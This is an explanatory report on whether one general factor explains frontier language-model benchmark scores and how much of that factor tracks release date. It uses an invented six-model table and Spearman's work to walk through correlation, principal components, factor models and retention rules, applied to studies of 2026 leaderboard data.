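# Does one general factor explain frontier-model benchmark scores, and how much of it follows release date?

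## The question and the ideas it needs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers and outside evaluators run benchmarks on language models to compare their abilities. For example, MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, GSM8K contains school arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval contains programming exercises. A leaderboard is a public table of many models' scores on the same benchmarks, usually with an overall ranking. For its leaderboard, Artificial Analysis runs every model through one set of benchmarks under the same conditions and publishes the separate scores beside a single aggregate index.

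Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve benchmarks from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. Every pair was positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. With correlations that high, a single number might summarize most of the leaderboard. But newer frontier models (the most capable ones of their time) beat older ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will tend to agree when the models come from different years, whatever the benchmarks measure.

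Researchers study this question with methods from psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities. They build a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and analyze the models as psychologists would analyze people who took a set of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did this with 591 models and 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. The method needs only a table of scores that differ between models, so it doesn't assume that a model thinks like a person.

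Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out an important weakness in the comparison with people. Psychologists draw their subjects from a natural population, whereas developers build each new model to improve on the last, so the "subjects" on a leaderboard come in a sequence.

### An invented leaderboard

A made-up example with six models and three benchmarks is enough to introduce the statistics. Scores are percentages of tasks solved.

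| Model | Release year | Knowledge | Coding | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 2024 | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| C | 2025 | 70 | 64 | 55 |
| D | 2025 | 68 | 56 | 47 |
| E | 2025 | 62 | 66 | 45 |
| F | 2025 | 60 | 54 | 53 |

The *variance* of a column measures how spread out its scores are. It is the average squared distance between each score and the column average. The knowledge scores average 55 and have a variance of about 245. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, here 15.6, and is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points, like the scores.

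A *standardised score* is a score's distance from the column average, measured in standard deviations. Model C's knowledge score of 70 is 15 points above average, so its standardised score is 0.96. Standardising lets us analyse columns with different units and spreads together.

The *correlation* between two benchmarks is the average, over all models, of the product of their standardised scores:

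$$r_{xy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{ix}\,z_{iy}$$

Here $z_{ix}$ is model $i$'s standardised score on benchmark $x$, and $n$ is the number of models. The correlation is 1 when the two columns rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no straight-line relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. In the invented table, knowledge and coding correlate at 0.96, knowledge and maths at 0.95, and coding and maths at 0.91. Model A, which is far below average on every benchmark, contributes 63 percent of the sum used to calculate the 0.96.

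### Spearman's schoolboys

Psychologists call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, a *positive manifold*. The classic report of it is by the English psychologist Charles Spearman. Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, worked with boys at an English preparatory school. He had their examination orders in four subjects and a ranking of their musical talent, and he tested how finely they could tell two tones apart. Thirty-three boys completed that test, and he set aside the eleven who took no music lessons, since practice sharpens the ear. These are the correlations he observed:

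| | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Classics** | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| **French** | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| **English** | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| **Maths** | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| **Pitch** | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive, but Spearman was more struck by their order. They shrink along each row and down each column, with one small exception in the maths row. A single common function that contributed most to classics and least to music would produce roughly this pattern. Separate abilities for language, number and hearing would more naturally produce clusters, and pitch and music should then correlate strongly, but their correlation is the lowest in the table.

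Spearman inferred that the correlations came from "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", present in each test to a different degree. He left the nature of this function out of the paper and wanted much more evidence before accepting even the general principle. Later work has confirmed the positive manifold, at least. Ilić and Gignac put the average correlation across a wide range of mental tests given to people at about 0.45 to 0.50. The *general factor*, or *g*, is the single statistical dimension that psychologists extract from a table of such correlations, and every test correlates positively with it.

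Spearman also faced a problem similar to the one with release dates. Older boys rank higher in school because they have had longer to learn, so exam rank partly reflects age. He therefore compared each boy's exam rank with his age rank. He placed a boy who was 20th in the exams and 22nd in age above one who was 15th in the exams and 16th in age, because the first boy did two places better than his age predicted and the second did only one place better.

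Correcting for age raised the correlation between school order and pitch discrimination from 0.45 (after allowance for measurement error) to 0.69. Age correlated strongly with school order (0.76) but hardly at all with pitch discrimination, so this is a case where a third variable hid part of a correlation rather than creating one.

Release date mostly raises the correlation between two benchmarks, because later models tend to score higher on both. Krakauer bluntly describes early models as bad at everything and late models as good at everything.

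### The same table within one year

Among only the four invented models from 2025, the correlation between knowledge and coding drops from 0.96 to 0.24, between knowledge and maths from 0.95 to 0.24, and between coding and maths from 0.91 to −0.19. Model E is the best of the four at coding and the worst at maths. Model F is last in knowledge and coding but second in maths. Someone choosing among these four would want to see all three columns, although across the full table any one column gives nearly the same information as the others.

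Something similar can happen with real benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks it compared, based on model rankings rather than raw scores. It warns that the range of release dates affects such figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will rank much the same on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, a window narrow enough that some rankings can differ between benchmarks.

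Measuring how closely scores follow release date requires two more terms. A *regression* here fits the straight line that best predicts a model's knowledge score from its release year. In the invented table, the line starts at 25 in 2023 and climbs 20 points a year, so it predicts 65 for 2025. A *residual* is the actual score minus the predicted one. It is +5 for model C, −5 for model F, and zero for A and B, which lie on the line. Spearman's comparison of school rank with age rank was a rough version of the same idea.

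*R²* is the share of the variance for which the prediction accounts:

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{\text{sum of squared distances from the average}}$$

For knowledge this is 1 − 68/1468, or 0.95. For coding it is 0.93 and for maths 0.92.

Real scores follow release date less closely, though still fairly closely. GPT-3 scored 43.9 on MMLU in May 2020, and GPT-4o scored 88.7 in May 2024, according to the timeline in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026). Krakauer found that, for models from 2019 to 2025, a linear fit on release date accounts for 47 percent of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These percentages are somewhat uncertain because many scores are missing from his data, and only 19 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks.

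We can then ask two questions about any leaderboard. How much of the difference between models across all its benchmarks can one axis summarise? How much of that axis does release date account for?

In the invented table, the answers to both questions are extreme. The best single weighted sum of the three standardised columns accounts for 96 percent of their total variance, and release year accounts for about 97 percent of the variance in the models' scores on that sum. Among the 2025 models alone, the best weighted sum accounts for 42 percent, not far above the minimum of one third for three columns. For the actual frontier models in the July 2026 snapshot, Zhu finds that release date accounts for about half of the variance in scores on the first factor (R² = 0.505).

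### One dimension or one ability

"There is a general factor" can mean two things, which people easily confuse. The statistical claim is that one dimension reproduces most of the differences in scores, so that most of a model's scores can be guessed from its position on that dimension. The causal claim is that a single ability inside the models produces those differences. Krakauer takes this distinction from the debate about human intelligence, where he separates "psychometric g", a regularity in test scores, from "psychological g", a capacity that explains why the tests correlate. Spearman held both views. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he regarded g as more than a statistic and connected it with "mental energy".

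The invented table shows that the first claim gives little support to the second. Each column is a yearly rise plus deviations that are largely unrelated to those in the other columns. No common ability was used to generate the scores, yet one axis still accounts for 96 percent of the variance. If a developer improved knowledge with more training text, coding with practice on programs, and maths with worked solutions, and made progress on all three every year, the leaderboard would look the same as if one underlying ability had grown and lifted all three scores. A high first-factor figure is consistent with both histories, so choosing between them requires other kinds of evidence.

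An axis can follow the calendar without being spurious. Children between five and fifteen grow taller and learn more words, so height and vocabulary correlate strongly across that age range. Both kinds of growth are real, but the correlation is a poor guide to whether tall ten-year-olds know more words than short ones. Release date likewise stands in for whatever arrives with newer models, and Zhu lists newer data, algorithms and post-training (the further training that follows a model's initial training on text). The date trend therefore contains genuine progress, which is why Zhu says that removing it "does not treat time as noise".

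Whether to remove the release-date trend from the scores depends on the question. Spearman used school rankings both with and without the effect of age. He took the rankings with age left in to represent a boy's present proficiency in Latin or mathematics, and provisionally read those with age removed as native capacity. Someone who wants to know how far language models have come since 2023 needs the date trend left in, because it shows that progress. The trend doesn't help a buyer choose between models released within the same few months, so the buyer has to look at the differences that remain without it.

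## Building the score matrix

Before factor-analysing a leaderboard, an analyst has to choose which models and benchmarks to include, what counts as one row, how to handle empty cells and which scale to put the scores on. Each choice can make the general factor look larger or smaller. Zhu, Krakauer and Epoch AI made different choices at almost every step.

### Which models

Zhu saved the public Artificial Analysis leaderboard page on 6 July 2026 and took all 548 rows. Krakauer picked 39 major releases from six developers, dating from February 2019 to December 2025. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used the organisation's own database and kept the models with at least eight benchmark scores.

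Including models with a wide range of ability makes the differences between them large compared with the noise in each score, but a few very weak models can produce most of the correlation. In the invented leaderboard, knowledge and coding correlated at 0.24 among the four models from 2025. Adding model A, the weak one from 2023, raises that correlation to 0.95 and the one between coding and maths from −0.19 to 0.90.

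Real leaderboards have this kind of range too. Zhu sorted 409 of the configurations into two groups by their overall pattern of scores. The larger group, with 302 configurations, had a median release date of September 2025 and averaged 13.7 on the Artificial Analysis index. The other 107 had a median release date of March 2026 and averaged 37.1. A correlation across all 409 partly measures the gap between those groups.

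Leaving out the weak models lowers the correlations instead, even if a single ability drives the scores. The true differences among the ten best models are small, so noise makes up more of the remaining variation. There is no natural population of models to sample from, so no range is the correct one. Zhu calls the leaderboard a convenience sample and limits the conclusions to the models on it.

### Which benchmarks

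Zhu's coverage rule required each benchmark to have scores from at least 60 models, and then each model to have scores on at least eight of the thirteen benchmarks that passed. APEX-Agents, a test of professional office tasks, failed because it had scores from only 26 models. Zhu also excluded MMMU-Pro, the only benchmark with images, because requiring it would have reduced the number of models with complete scores from 96 to at most 66. That left twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations.

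Zhu confirmed these minimums by counting the available scores, without looking at their values. An analyst who has seen the correlations can drop a benchmark that correlates weakly with the others and get a larger general factor.

These are the twelve benchmarks, with the number of the original 548 configurations that had a score on each and their later history in the Artificial Analysis index:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Configurations with a score | In the index since June 2026 |
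|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 513 | Removed in September |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 509 | Gave way to HLE-Diamond in October |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 507 | Removed in October |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 441 | Removed in October |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 437 | Removed in June |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 428 | Gave way to τ³-Banking in June |
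| CritPt | Research-level physics | 422 | Gave way to a harder subset in October |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Computer tasks in a terminal | 421 | Gave way to version 2.1 in June |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, with a penalty for wrong answers | 418 | Revised in October |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Computer tasks in a terminal | 121 | Gave way to version 4.0 in September |
| GDPval | Paid professional work | 117 | Removed in October |
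| τ³-Banking | Banking tasks with tools | 112 | Gave way to AutomationBench-AA in September |

The mix of benchmarks affects the result. If ten of the twelve were programming tests, the first factor would mostly reflect programming ability. Zhu's set is more varied, but it includes two versions of Terminal-Bench and two tests from the τ-Bench family. Tests that share a format and a type of task tend to correlate for that reason alone, which raises the average correlation a little.

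A *saturated* benchmark, one on which the best models all score about the same, usually weakens the general factor. If every strong model scores between 95 and 97 percent, much of the remaining difference is noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the error they would expect in that gap. They rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated, but that count depends on how they estimated the error. When they changed one assumption about how error depends on the number of test questions, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories, although their order stayed much the same.

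Saturation may explain why HumanEval and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) correlate at only 0.04 in Krakauer's data. Krakauer takes this as a sign that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. But the early models have no MMLU-Pro scores, so the comparison uses only later models, and Akhtar and colleagues name HumanEval as a benchmark that saturated quickly. A correlation near zero is therefore unsurprising, even if the two abilities rose together.

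A benchmark that is too hard also fails to separate models. Most models in Zhu's data score close to zero on CritPt, so it can't distinguish the middling models from the weak ones. Epoch AI uses only benchmarks created in 2023 or later, which removes many saturated tests but can't prevent scores near zero.

### What counts as one row

Many models let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. The Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists five such settings for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. An analyst can give each setting its own row or keep one row per base model.

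Giving each configuration of a model its own row is useful because a customer runs a particular configuration, and configurations can differ a lot in cost and performance. But rows for the same model are not independent, and duplicates can strengthen or weaken the general factor, depending on which models have them. Suppose the invented leaderboard listed model C twice among the four models from 2025, with identical scores. The correlation between knowledge and coding would rise from 0.24 to 0.36. If it listed model E twice instead, the correlation would fall to 0.06.

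Duplicate rows have a more predictable effect on precision. The calculated margin of error on a correlation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rows, so listing every model four times would halve it without adding any information.

Different settings of one model rarely produce identical rows of scores. Extra reasoning may help much more with maths than with recalling facts, and such uneven differences weaken the general factor. Zhu's analysis plan called for one row per base model, but the published analysis mainly uses configurations and reports the change. As a check, Zhu removed the labels for reasoning, effort and preview versions from the model names and kept the row with the highest index score for each base model. This left 89 base models with all twelve scores, compared with 96 configurations. The first factor's share of common variance rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent,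 so the extra configurations had not inflated Zhu's main result.

Epoch AI merges each model's settings into one row and keeps the highest score on each benchmark. This removes the duplicates, but the merged row can combine a maths score from one setting with a coding score from another. If a setting raises the score on one benchmark but lowers it on another, the merged row hides the trade-off, and the correlation between those benchmarks will tend to be too high.

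Keeping one row per base model still doesn't make the rows independent. Two successive releases from one developer count as two base models even when they share most of their training data and methods. The problem is worse on leaderboards that accept submissions from anyone. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. Many were fine-tunes (models given further training), merges (combinations of existing models) or quantizations (compressed copies) of a few base architectures.

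Hardy and colleagues warn that this dependence makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the estimated structure towards the largest model families. Their model includes the contributor and the architecture, and they find that contributor information accounts for about 9 percent of the score variance that matters for rankings. An analyst with a smaller table could at least resample whole model families, instead of single rows, to calculate margins of error.

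### Empty cells

Zhu's table of 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks has 5,052 cells, of which 4,108 (81 percent) contain a score. Almost all of the empty cells (918 of 944) are in three columns: GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and τ³-Banking.

Zhu used *complete-case analysis*, which keeps only the rows with no missing scores. This avoids having to estimate missing scores and bases every correlation on the same models. However, it leaves only 96 configurations and 28 percent of the available scores. The original plan was to include 180 to 220 base models.

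These 96 configurations are also a selected group. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced new versions of those three benchmarks on 16 June 2026, less than three weeks before Zhu's snapshot, and had probably run them on only some of its older models by July. In April, Mikhail Doroshenko's leaderboard newsletter listed 339 entries for the previous version of GDPval, compared with 117 for the new version in the snapshot.

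To have all twelve scores, a configuration also needed results on Terminal-Bench Hard and τ²-Bench, which Artificial Analysis had just replaced. Most of the complete rows therefore probably belong to models released before mid-June that were still important enough to retest. This should favour strong models of similar age, which would narrow the range of scores and lower the correlations. But if Artificial Analysis also retested a few old models for comparison, those models could widen the range and raise the correlations.

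Zhu planned two checks on the missing data but didn't run them. *Full-information maximum likelihood* would estimate the factors from the scores each row has, without filling the gaps. *Multiple imputation* would fill each gap several times with different plausible values, so that the result reflects the uncertainty about them. Both methods assume that the available scores can account for why the others are missing. Without these checks, we don't know how much selection affects Zhu's result.

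Krakauer's matrix is much emptier, with scores in 42 percent of its cells. Coverage ranges from 77 percent for MMLU to 21 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Old benchmarks have few scores from recent models, and recent benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out. Krakauer uses *pairwise-complete* data, which means each correlation includes every model with scores on both benchmarks, with a minimum of five models. This keeps more of the data, but one correlation may cover models from 2020 to 2024 and another only models from 2024 and 2025. Together, the correlations may form a table that no single set of models could produce.

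Some of Krakauer's scores come from outside evaluators and others from developers' technical reports and model cards. Developers can use different prompts or allow different numbers of attempts, which adds noise and lowers the correlations between benchmarks. But a developer that uses generous settings on every benchmark raises all its scores together, which raises the correlations. Developers can also leave out benchmarks on which a model did badly, making its abilities look more even than they are. Zhu's data largely avoid these problems because Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself.

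Epoch AI fills the gaps in its score matrix by *nearest-neighbour imputation*. For each missing score, the method finds the five models with the most similar results on the benchmarks they share. It then averages those models' scores on the benchmark in question, giving closer matches more weight. This lets Epoch AI analyse many benchmarks together, although few models have been tested on all of them.

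The method assumes part of what the analysis is meant to test. It treats models that score alike on some benchmarks as alike on the others, which is true to the extent that there is a general factor. Suppose model E, one of the four invented models of 2025, were missing its coding score of 66. Its closest match on knowledge and maths is model D, which scored 56 on coding. Copying that score to model E raises the correlation between knowledge and coding from 0.24 to 0.79. Model E was unusual because it was the best of the four at coding, and the copied score removes that information.

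Averaging over five neighbours is less crude, but it still removes most of what is specific to a model. The bias grows with the number of gaps. Epoch AI's analysis includes at least eighteen benchmarks, so a model with the minimum of eight scores has more than half its row filled in. Epoch AI reports its result for only this way of filling gaps. Comparing it with results from complete rows or multiple imputation would show how much the first component depends on the filling method.

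### The scale of the scores

Most of Zhu's benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved. But GDPval uses an Elo rating, which is based on how often judges prefer a model's work to that of other models, and AA-Omniscience subtracts points for wrong answers. Standardising removes the differences in units but doesn't change the shape of each column's distribution.

The shape matters most when scores cluster at one end. Suppose the six invented models also take a very hard physics test, and models A to F score 0, 0, 30, 5, 2 and 1 percent. These scores put the models in the same order as their knowledge scores, except that A and B tie. The ordinary correlation between the two tests is only 0.53, because model C's 30 percent is so far from the rest. Replacing the scores with ranks raises the correlation to 0.99.

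Converting scores to ranks can also lower a correlation. In the original invented table, knowledge and coding correlate at 0.96 on raw scores but at 0.83 on ranks, because a 20-point gap between models A and B becomes a gap of one place. Ranks limit the effect of extreme scores, whether those scores raise or lower the correlation. But they also discard the size of the differences, so a gap of a tenth of a point between adjacent models counts as much as a gap of 20 points.

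The *logit* is a compromise for scores that are proportions:

$$\operatorname{logit}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the share of tasks solved. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where small differences in raw scores can reflect large differences in ability. On the 44 tasks of Terminal-Bench Hard, going from one solved task to two counts about eight times as much as going from 22 to 23. This recovers information from tests that are nearly too easy or too hard, but it also magnifies the effect of luck, since one lucky answer can greatly raise a weak model's logit score. A score of zero has no finite logit, so the analyst has to replace it with a small positive number, and the choice can affect the result.

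Epoch AI applies the logit before filling in missing scores. Zhu used raw scores for the main analysis, then repeated it with ranks and with logits. Both transformations raised the first factor's share above 90 percent, as one would expect if scores bunched near zero were weakening the raw correlations. CritPt has the most skewed scores in Zhu's data, followed by Humanity's Last Exam.

### The leaderboard since July 2026

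Artificial Analysis has changed both the grading and the makeup of this battery since Zhu's snapshot. On 6 August, it switched to a new language model for grading Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' scores on the overall index changed by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7. It also removed two of Zhu's twelve columns, IFBench in June and GPQA Diamond on 4 September, because it judged them saturated, meaning they could no longer separate the best models (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

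The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* shows that the index has been at version 5.0.1 since November 2026 and contains nine benchmarks. Zhu analysed none of them in their current versions. AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Terminal-Bench remain in revised form, and HLE-Diamond has replaced Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench and a revised GDPval outside the index.

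The snapshot also omits all models released after 6 July. GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5, Kimi K3 and Muse Spark 1.1 had joined the leaderboard by 17 July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had joined by early September, and Artificial Analysis reported on Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and Mistral Large 4 on 6 October.

These models can't simply be added to Zhu's matrix as new rows. Claude Opus 5's index score went from 63 in August to 51 in September, after Artificial Analysis changed the benchmarks. Extending the matrix would require running the new models on the retired versions of the tests, or enough of the old models on the new versions.

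## Extracting the factor and computing its share

Zhu's 96 complete rows give 66 correlations, one for each pair of the twelve benchmarks. Analysts can reduce these correlations to a few dimensions with either principal component analysis or the common-factor model. Each method has its own percentage for the size of the first dimension, and the two percentages are easy to confuse.

Zhu first checked that the table was suitable for factor analysis. The Kaiser–Meyer–Olkin measure compares the correlation between each pair of benchmarks with the correlation that remains when the other benchmarks are held constant. It is close to 1 when most of the correlation is shared widely among the benchmarks. Zhu's data reached 0.933, and analysts usually want at least 0.8. The benchmarks therefore have plenty of common variance to analyse, though it could come from several factors rather than one.

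### Eigenvalues and the first principal component

Take any weighted sum of a model's standardised scores, with weights whose squares add up to 1. Its variance across the models is

$$\mathbf{w}^\top R\,\mathbf{w}=\sum_{j}\sum_{l} w_j\,w_l\,r_{jl}$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights, $R$ is the table of correlations and $r_{jl}$ is the correlation between benchmarks $j$ and $l$. The variance is large when the benchmarks with large weights rise and fall together.

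The *first principal component*, or PC1, is the weighted sum with the largest possible variance. That variance is the first *eigenvalue* of the table, $\ell_1$, and the weights form the first *eigenvector*, $\mathbf{v}_1$. They satisfy

$$R\,\mathbf{v}_1=\ell_1\mathbf{v}_1$$

The second component has the largest variance of any weighted sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as benchmarks. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues add up to the number of benchmarks, $p$. This gives the first of the two percentages:

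$$\text{PC1's share of total variance}=\frac{\ell_1}{p}$$

For the six invented models, the eigenvalues are 2.88, 0.09 and 0.03, so PC1 accounts for 2.88/3, or 96 percent, of the total variance. Its weights are 0.583 for knowledge, 0.575 for coding and 0.574 for maths, so it is almost a plain average of the three columns. For the four invented models from 2025, the eigenvalues are 1.25, 1.19 and 0.56, and no single component accounts for most of the variance.

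Zhu's first eigenvalue is 9.53, so PC1 explains 9.53/12, or 79.4 percent, of the total variance. The second component, with an eigenvalue of 0.91, explains 7.6 percent, and the other ten explain the remaining 13 percent.

These figures add little to the average correlation. If all pairs of $p$ benchmarks had the same correlation $r$, the first eigenvalue would be $1+(p-1)r$. An eigenvalue of 9.53 corresponds to a correlation of 0.78, and the average rank correlation in Zhu's data is 0.79. PC1's share also tends to be higher when there are fewer benchmarks. If every correlation were 0.5, PC1 would explain 67 percent of the variance in three benchmarks but only 54 percent in twelve.

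### The common-factor model

PC1 is a weighted sum of whole scores, including whatever is specific to one benchmark and whatever is luck. The common-factor model separates these from the part that benchmarks share. For one language model, it says

$$\mathbf{z}=\Lambda\mathbf{f}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of the model's $p$ standardised scores, and $\mathbf{f}$ is its position on each of $k$ common factors. $\Lambda$ is a table of loadings with one row per benchmark and one column per factor. The last term, $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, is the part of each score that the factors don't explain. The method assumes that these specific parts are unrelated to the factors and to each other, so the factors must account for all the correlation between benchmarks. The correlations should then be

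$$\Sigma=\Lambda\Phi\Lambda^\top+\Psi$$

- $\Sigma$ is the table of correlations that the factor model implies.
- $\Lambda^\top$ is $\Lambda$ with its rows and columns exchanged.
- $\Phi$ is the table of correlations between the factors. If the factors are uncorrelated, it has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it drops out of the formula.
- $\Psi$ has the variance of each benchmark's specific part on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

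When factors are uncorrelated, the sum of a benchmark's squared loadings is its *communality*, the proportion of its variance that it shares with the other benchmarks. Its *specific variance* is 1 minus the communality.

In a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. For the six invented models, loadings of 0.999 for knowledge, 0.957 for coding and 0.953 for maths reproduce all three correlations. PC1's loadings (its weights multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue) are 0.989, 0.976 and 0.974. The product of the coding and maths loadings is 0.95, but the actual correlation is 0.91. PC1 overstates this correlation because it also includes some variance specific to individual benchmarks.

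The exact fit is not evidence for the common-factor model, because three loadings can usually match three correlations. The fit also gives the knowledge test a specific variance of 0.003, as if that test measured only the common factor. Small or highly correlated tables often produce such extreme values, and these values matter for Zhu's result.

Zhu chose the common-factor model to study what the benchmarks share. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, makes a related case against principal components. They capture as much variance as possible, including measurement error, so they fit the observed benchmarks closely but generalise less well to new ones.

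But the common-factor model has a weakness too. It assumes that the parts of the scores specific to each benchmark are unrelated, which is doubtful for the two versions of Terminal-Bench in Zhu's data. Under that assumption, anything the two versions share beyond general ability has to go into a common factor.

Zhu estimated the loadings by *maximum likelihood*, which means finding the loadings and specific variances that would make the observed correlations most probable if scores were normally distributed. CritPt scores are far from normal, since most models score near zero.

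### The first factor's share of common variance

The second percentage compares the factors with each other. It is the first factor's sum of squared loadings divided by the sum for all extracted factors:

$$\text{first factor's share of common variance}=\frac{S_1}{S_1+S_2+\dots+S_k}$$

Here $S_i$ is the sum of all the benchmarks' squared loadings on the $i$-th of $k$ uncorrelated factors. Zhu extracted three factors, with sums of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. These total 10.45, so the first factor's share is 7.79/10.45, or 74.5 percent. Zhu had predicted before the analysis that it would exceed 50 percent.

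If Zhu had extracted only one factor, the numerator and denominator would have been equal and the share would have been 100 percent, however weak the factor was. An informative share therefore requires extracting at least two factors, even if the data support only one. The share also depends on how many factors the analyst extracts, because each additional factor can change both the loadings and the total.

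Studies also report a different percentage, the factor's share of total variance, which is its sum of squared loadings divided by the number of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks and 156 models from Artificial Analysis and found that a single common factor accounted for 75 percent of total variance. The equivalent for Zhu's first factor is 7.79/12, or 65 percent, so the near match between 75 and Zhu's 74.5 is a coincidence.

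### How many factors to keep

Extracting too few factors merges distinct abilities, and extracting too many splits one ability across several factors. Researchers have several rules for choosing the number, and these often give different answers.

#### The Kaiser rule

The Kaiser rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a factor should explain at least as much variance as a single benchmark. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* (Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper, 2021) cites a review in which 55 percent of studies used this rule. The rule regularly keeps too many factors, because chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. For the four invented models from 2025, it would keep two factors (eigenvalues 1.25 and 1.19), although the three benchmark columns are only weakly correlated. Four rows of random numbers in three columns would typically give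 a first eigenvalue of around 2.

The rule also works only if the eigenvalues are scaled correctly. Krakauer applied it to four benchmarks in successive periods and found a second eigenvalue above 1 in two periods: 1.24 for three models released up to February 2023, and 1.88 for four models released from September 2024. But Krakauer's formulas divide by the number of models $n$ when standardising the scores and by $n-1$ when calculating the correlations, which makes every eigenvalue too large by a factor of $n/(n-1)$. Correcting this lowers the first value to 0.83, which is below the threshold, and the second to 1.41, which is still above it. However, random scores for four models would often give a second eigenvalue above 1 too, and Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

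#### Parallel analysis

Braeken and van Assen, in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, call parallel analysis the "current gold standard" among the popular rules. It allows for chance as follows:

1. Generate a table of random numbers with as many rows and columns as the real score matrix.
2. Calculate the eigenvalues of its correlation table.
3. Repeat this many times, and find the 95th percentile of the first eigenvalue, of the second, and so on.
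4. Keep the real factors in order until one has an eigenvalue below its random-data line.

For 96 rows and 12 columns, Zhu found cutoffs of 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second. In the real data, the first eigenvalue is 9.53, far above its cutoff. The second is 0.91, below both its cutoff and Kaiser's cutoff of 1, so both rules keep one factor.

The cutoff for the second factor is questionable, however. Cosemans and colleagues explain that random data with no factors are the right comparison only for the first eigenvalue. Once one factor is established, the second eigenvalue should be compared with random data that contain exactly one factor.

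This matters a great deal when the first factor is so strong. The twelve eigenvalues must add up to 12, and the first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. The second would need 64 percent of that remainder to reach 1.57, so even a real and useful second ability would probably fail such a test.

A rough calculation gives a fairer threshold for the second eigenvalue. For random data with twelve benchmarks and 96 models, the largest eigenvalue is about $(1+\sqrt{p/n})^2$, or 1.83, if the eigenvalues average 1. Zhu's eigenvalues after the first average 2.47/11, or 0.22, so the threshold falls to about 0.4. The second eigenvalue, 0.91, is more than twice that. This estimate assumes that the benchmarks have similar specific variances, and one benchmark that shared little with the others could raise the threshold considerably. Zhu would have to run the revised test to settle this.

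*GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of strategic reasoning, did make this comparison for the second factor. It measured how well twelve language models played 50 games. The first factor accounted for 38 percent of the variance, above the 33 percent threshold for data with no factors. The second accounted for 16 percent, less than the 18 percent for data with exactly one factor, so the analysis kept only the first.

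#### The Bayesian information criterion

The Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, compares how well different numbers of factors fit the data and adds a penalty for complexity:

$$\text{BIC}=-2\ln L+q\ln n$$

$L$ is the model's maximum likelihood, $q$ is the number of estimated parameters and $n$ is the number of rows. The analyst chooses the number of factors with the lowest BIC. For twelve benchmarks, one factor requires 24 parameters and four factors require 54. With 96 rows, the extra 30 parameters raise the penalty by about 137, so four factors have a lower BIC than one only if their better fit more than offsets that increase.

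The four-factor model had the best BIC in Zhu's data. Zhu discounts this because BIC improves whenever a new factor's gain in fit outweighs the penalty for extra parameters, even if the factor explains very little common variance. When benchmarks correlate this strongly, their specific variances are small, so even slight patterns in the remaining variation become detectable. BIC also treats the 96 rows as independent, which they are not.

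#### What the disagreement means

Parallel analysis and BIC test in different ways whether a pattern is more than chance, whereas Kaiser's rule tests whether a factor accounts for at least as much variance as one benchmark. A second factor in Zhu's data could therefore be real but small. The second eigenvalue, 0.91, is less than the variance of a single benchmark but almost six times the average of the remaining ten eigenvalues.

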